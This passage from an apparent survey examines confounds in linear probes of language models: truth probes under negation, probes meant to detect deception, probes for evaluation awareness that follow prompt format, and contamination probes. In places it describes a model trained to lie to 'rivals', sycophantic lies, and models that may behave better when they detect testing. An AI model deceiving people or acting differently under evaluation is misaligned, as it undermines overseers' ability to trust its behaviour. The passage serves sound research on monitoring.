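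In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probes from the middle layers did well. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that does not. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7 and equal at layer 12, and in the middle layers the direction that does not reverse had the larger share. Apparently the model first represents whether the city and the country match, and only later combines this with *not*.

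Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of their model, so choosing layers that were too early cannot explain the earlier failure. They also used an older model, a multi-layer probe and statements on many subjects, any of which could have contributed. Poulis and colleagues used an easier test, with a single sentence pattern and *not* always in the same place. Their probes generalised much less well when statements required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

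A probe may also fail on altered statements because the model no longer represents their truth clearly. To test this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, both trained and tested probes on altered statements. They added typos, negated the statements, changed the word order or translated them into French and Spanish. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and it fell as the altered versions became less like ordinary text. Because the probes could adapt to the alterations, this drop is better evidence about the model than the failure of a probe trained only on the original statements. Some of the drop may still come from the alterations themselves, because enough typos can make a name unrecognisable to anyone.

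### When the truth is also the expected answer

Some researchers hope to use probes for truth to detect deception by a language model. This use adds another confound, because in ordinary training data the true answer is usually also the answer the model should give.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) separated the two with a game. Each prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, followed by a question about it from an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

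| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On questions from allies, the true answer is also the required answer, so a probe trained only on those questions has the same labels for either target. On questions from rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer always add up to 1.

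Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well, until it answered every rival in the test falsely. At the last layer, a probe trained only on ally questions then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival questions. The probe could only rank nearly every pair backwards if the vectors contained the relevant information, so the low score is not a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on questions from both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same vectors.

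This comparison is not quite fair, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. A test with Llama-3.1-8B avoids this problem. It applied two probes to the same vectors. Both probes were trained on ally questions, but with different system prompts, and both were perfect on new ally questions. On rival questions, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The difference must come from the probes, since everything else was the same.

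Training on allies alone does not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models had learned to give rivals a constant answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes for these models scored 0.815 and 0.969. The training labels don't determine whether a probe will be reversed. In all these tests the prompt states the bit, so the probes may be reading a copy of the prompt, and the results don't establish that they detect what the model represents as true.

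Training on more varied data has also helped with more natural material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the others, but they missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types of data together scored high on all of them. Probes can also make the reverse error. In tests described in *Position* (2026), published deception probes often classified honest responses as deceptive when the prompt openly asked for sarcasm or for a translation of somebody else's lie.

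### Evaluation prompts and their format

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so researchers have trained probes to detect this "evaluation awareness". They usually train the probes on benchmark questions, labelled as evaluation, and real users' requests, labelled as deployment. But benchmark questions often have a rigid format, such as four options marked A to D, which is rare in users' requests.

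Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately. She had another language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions, and she used the first lines of dialogues from a benchmark as casually formatted evaluation prompts. She also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation. Standard training used only the first and third rows, and paired training used all four.

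| Prompts | Correct label | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Benchmark dialogues, casual format | evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' requests | deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

After standard training, the probe's predictions followed the format in nearly every case. Rewriting users' requests in a formal, academic style without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout rather than the tone.

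Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer correlated with the label. That seems too strong, because the probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources. It could have learned to recognise those sources, or the style of the model that rewrote the prompts. She also tested both probes on 920 prompts from benchmarks for harmful requests, and both classified every prompt as deployment. The error is understandable, since those prompts closely resemble what a user might type, but it does not suggest that the paired probe had a general concept of evaluation.

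Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test what models answer when asked directly. Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, where the best model reached only 0.622. In another test, they reworded prompts from a different dataset. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe is therefore unlikely to depend on exact phrasing. But rewording is a weaker control than Devbunova's, because the two groups of prompts can still differ in content.

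### Classifiers that see only the text

Training a classifier that has no access to the language model can show how much the wording reveals. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

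They then replaced the harmful content and kept the sentence structure, so that *How to make a bomb* became *How to make a bread*. The probes should have labelled these requests harmless, but did so only 8% to 37% of the time. After the researchers also paraphrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. This worked on the original test because its harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, each with its own phrasing.

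### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions appeared in a model's training text. The model may then score well because it has memorised the answers. Companies rarely publish their training text, so some researchers look for contamination by training a probe to separate items the model has seen from items it has not.

Suitable unseen items are hard to find. WikiMIA, a common dataset for this task, takes its seen items from Wikipedia texts about events before a model's training ended, and its unseen items from texts about later events. The two groups differ in subjects, names and vocabulary. Someone who has never used the model can sort many of the items by the events they mention, and a probe can do the same even if the model has memorised nothing.

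Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how far such differences go. His surface classifier combines four kinds of information:

- the average of the model's context-free word vectors;
- the frequencies of short character sequences;
- simple counts, such as length and the share of digits;
- how probable the text is according to a different model that has not trained on it.

This classifier was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA. A contamination probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on the same dataset. That had looked like progress, but on models tested with seen and unseen items from the same benchmarks, the probe's AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519.

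Braun's control has the same purpose as the control tasks for syntax, but it measures how well a surface classifier can predict the label from the text alone, rather than what a probe can memorise. The obvious use is to subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and attribute the difference to memorisation by the language model. Braun tried this on simulated data without contamination, where a sound test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

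| Features in the surface classifier | Its accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2 | 3 |
| 400 | 60.9 | 53 |
| 1,200 | 57.0 | 99 |

With more features and the same few hundred items, the classifier is less able to pick out the useful features. Its accuracy falls, so the probe's lead grows for a reason unrelated to the language model.

Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Layer 0 contains only context-free word vectors, so memorisation should show up in later layers. He takes a weighted sum of the probe's accuracy $\mathrm{BA}_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, with weights $w_\ell$ that sum to zero. Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy, which is the same at every layer, therefore doesn't change the result. Braun instead uses the surface classifier to check whether the test is valid, and gives no verdict if it can distinguish the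 two sets.

Surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. To measure this, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups that differ in a surface feature, and trains a second probe to separate them. Neither group was in the training text, so memorisation cannot explain this probe's accuracy $\mathrm{BA}^{\mathrm{unseen}}_\ell$. The final statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell \left(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}^{\mathrm{unseen}}_\ell\right).$$

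The probe uses only the model's vectors from the question. Vectors taken after the answer could reflect how well the model predicted that answer. A probe trained on them might then detect only that the model does well on these questions, which is what contamination was supposed to explain.

### What remained after the control

Braun applied the test to three collections. The Pile is the published training text of the Pythia models, part of which was held out from training. PIQA is a benchmark of questions about everyday physical tasks. Oren and colleagues had inserted some of its test questions, either 7 or 50 times, into the training text of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Because they chose the questions at random, the seen and unseen ones don't differ systematically on the surface.

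| Seen and unseen items | Surface classifier (%) | p-values of the test |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, split by date | 85.5–85.6 | no verdict |
| Pile, training and held-out text | 49.0–52.1 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| PIQA, inserted 7 times | 50.9–51.4 | 0.07 and 0.80 |
| PIQA, inserted 50 times | 50.8–51.5 | 0.22 and 0.31 |

The only positive signals came from WikiMIA, where the surface classifier could separate the sets without the model. Where the classifier could not separate them, Braun found no significant sign of contamination. He treats the Pile as a negative control, but the models had seen its training text about once, so the null result there also means the test could not detect a single exposure.

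One PIQA result looked like a detection at first (p = 0.0075). It came from the questions inserted 7 times, although questions inserted 50 times should leave a stronger trace. It also depended on Braun's random split of the unseen items. Different splits changed the correction by more than the statistic varied under chance alone, and including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The models may have kept some trace of the questions despite the null results. In simulations, the test usually detected differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy, but the correction was much noisier on real text, so the test is probably less sensitive there. A non-linear probe might also find something that this one missed. Still, Braun describes the 50-repetition model as having demonstrably memorised the questions, so its result makes it doubtful that a linear probe can reliably detect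 contamination.

Few benchmarks allow a fair test of this kind, because nobody withheld a comparable set of questions. Braun suggests that the creators of new benchmarks withhold a random subset of the questions, so that later researchers can compare published and unpublished questions that differ only by chance.
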